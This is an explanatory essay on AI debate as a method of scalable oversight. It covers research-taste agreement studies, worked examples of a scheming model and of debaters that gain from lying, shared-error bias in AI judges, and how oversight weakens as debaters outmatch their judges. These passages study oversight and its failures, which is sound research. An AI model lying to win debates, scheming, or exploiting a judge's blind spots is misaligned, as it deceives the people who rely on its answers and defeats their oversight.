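A debate is supposed to end with something the judge can check, such as a quotation or a sum. Debates about some of the questions developers most want help with may never reach that point.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

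Agreement this low limits how accurate the researchers can be. If one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher picks it with probability q and errs independently, two researchers will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% then means each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means 80%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less often than that.

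The improvement is mildly encouraging for debate. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, an error an opponent can point out. But part of the improvement may have come from leaving out the less confident preferences.

An AI judge wouldn't yet solve the problem. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers agreed unusually well. Other researchers matched those researchers' preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model tested, Claude Fable 5.

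In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks in safety research have no clear standard of success and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, is a co-author. Breaking such a task into parts may leave some that still require judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Debate can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is unclear how often this is true of safety research.

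Combining the parts is also difficult because they may not be independent. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, they reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption and would fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the probability is about 33%.

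A critic could examine every one of those papers and find no mistakes. It could object that the papers share an assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how much they overlap. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to make that estimate, because they mostly assume that the answers to the parts of a question combine straightforwardly.

### What a lie costs

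Witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, companies risk fines, and politicians risk their reputations. An AI debater that lies risks only losing the current debate. Later judges won't remember the lie, and if it works, training makes similar lies more common.

A penalty for caught lies could remove a debater's incentive to lie. Suppose a debater with a wrong answer wins 20% of its debates if it argues honestly. If it invents evidence, the judge catches it 60% of the time and it wins the other 40%. When a win is worth 1 point and a loss nothing, lying earns twice as many points on average as honesty. A penalty of a third of a point for each caught lie would make the two equal, since 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and any larger penalty would favour honesty.

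The fine must rise steeply as the judge gets worse at catching lies. If the judge caught only 10% of lies and lying won the other 90% of debates, the fine would have to exceed 7 points. A fine that large would do great damage whenever the judge wrongly fined an honest debater. Penalties therefore work best where someone can check claims reliably, as the outside checker did in *RLAC*.

Designers could also give debaters a reputation by showing the judge how often each one's past claims had failed a check. This would help most when the debaters were different models, because two copies of one model would share much of the same record, and the judge could learn little from it about which to believe.

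### A judge that the debaters outmatch

Debate helps keep the judge alert by presenting an objection every time, but it can't make the judge examine it. Some AI judges checked less when they had a critic to rely on, much as buyers became less careful when sellers had rivals.

An AI judge can be partial even though it has no party to defend. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that, after allowing for accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

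Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors can lead a judge to approve a false answer. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. If both debaters are copies of one model, the judge has no reason to favour either, but it may still favour a mistake that all three share. The proposer then states the falsehood, the critic doesn't object, and the judge approves it.

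Using a different kind of judge may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each possible verdict and write no reasoning. In the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident but disagreed with human graders, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive language models from the same developers made these errors too.

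Letting judges confer does not seem to help either. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small AI judges became less accurate in every set-up where they criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own.

Human judges have different blind spots from AI systems, but they may have more at stake. A company that has spent heavily on a model will want to hear that it is safe, and Irving has warned that people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

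The gap in ability is the hardest condition to fix, because debate exists to supervise systems more capable than their judges. Engels and colleagues measured its effect with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. They measured models' general ability with ratings based on which models' answers people preferred. They then staged debates on questions that invite common misconceptions.

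More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge than weaker ones. This is consistent with evenly matched arguments cancelling out, and it suggests that the judge's ability matters more than the debaters'. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

Engels and colleagues estimated from the trends that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points, even if developers bridged the gap with the best possible chain of intermediate models. A judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time. The estimate comes from a simple form of debate in which each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so it may not apply to better designs.

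People face a similar gap when they judge AI debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters moved opinions on British policy questions 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue.

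The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

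Each listener heard only one side, so the study resembles consultancy more than debate. Policy questions also have no answer key, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of the AI systems' effect had faded when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, but that wouldn't protect a debate judge, who decides at once.

Listeners' failure to notice false claims is a good reason to have an opponent point them out. But a critic limited to 150 words can't answer 37 claims, so it has to choose one or two. In the original proposal for debate, refuting one crucial claim should be enough to win, but a judge impressed by the number of claims may overlook the one that failed. A word limit on the critic alone could therefore leave the proposer with an advantage.
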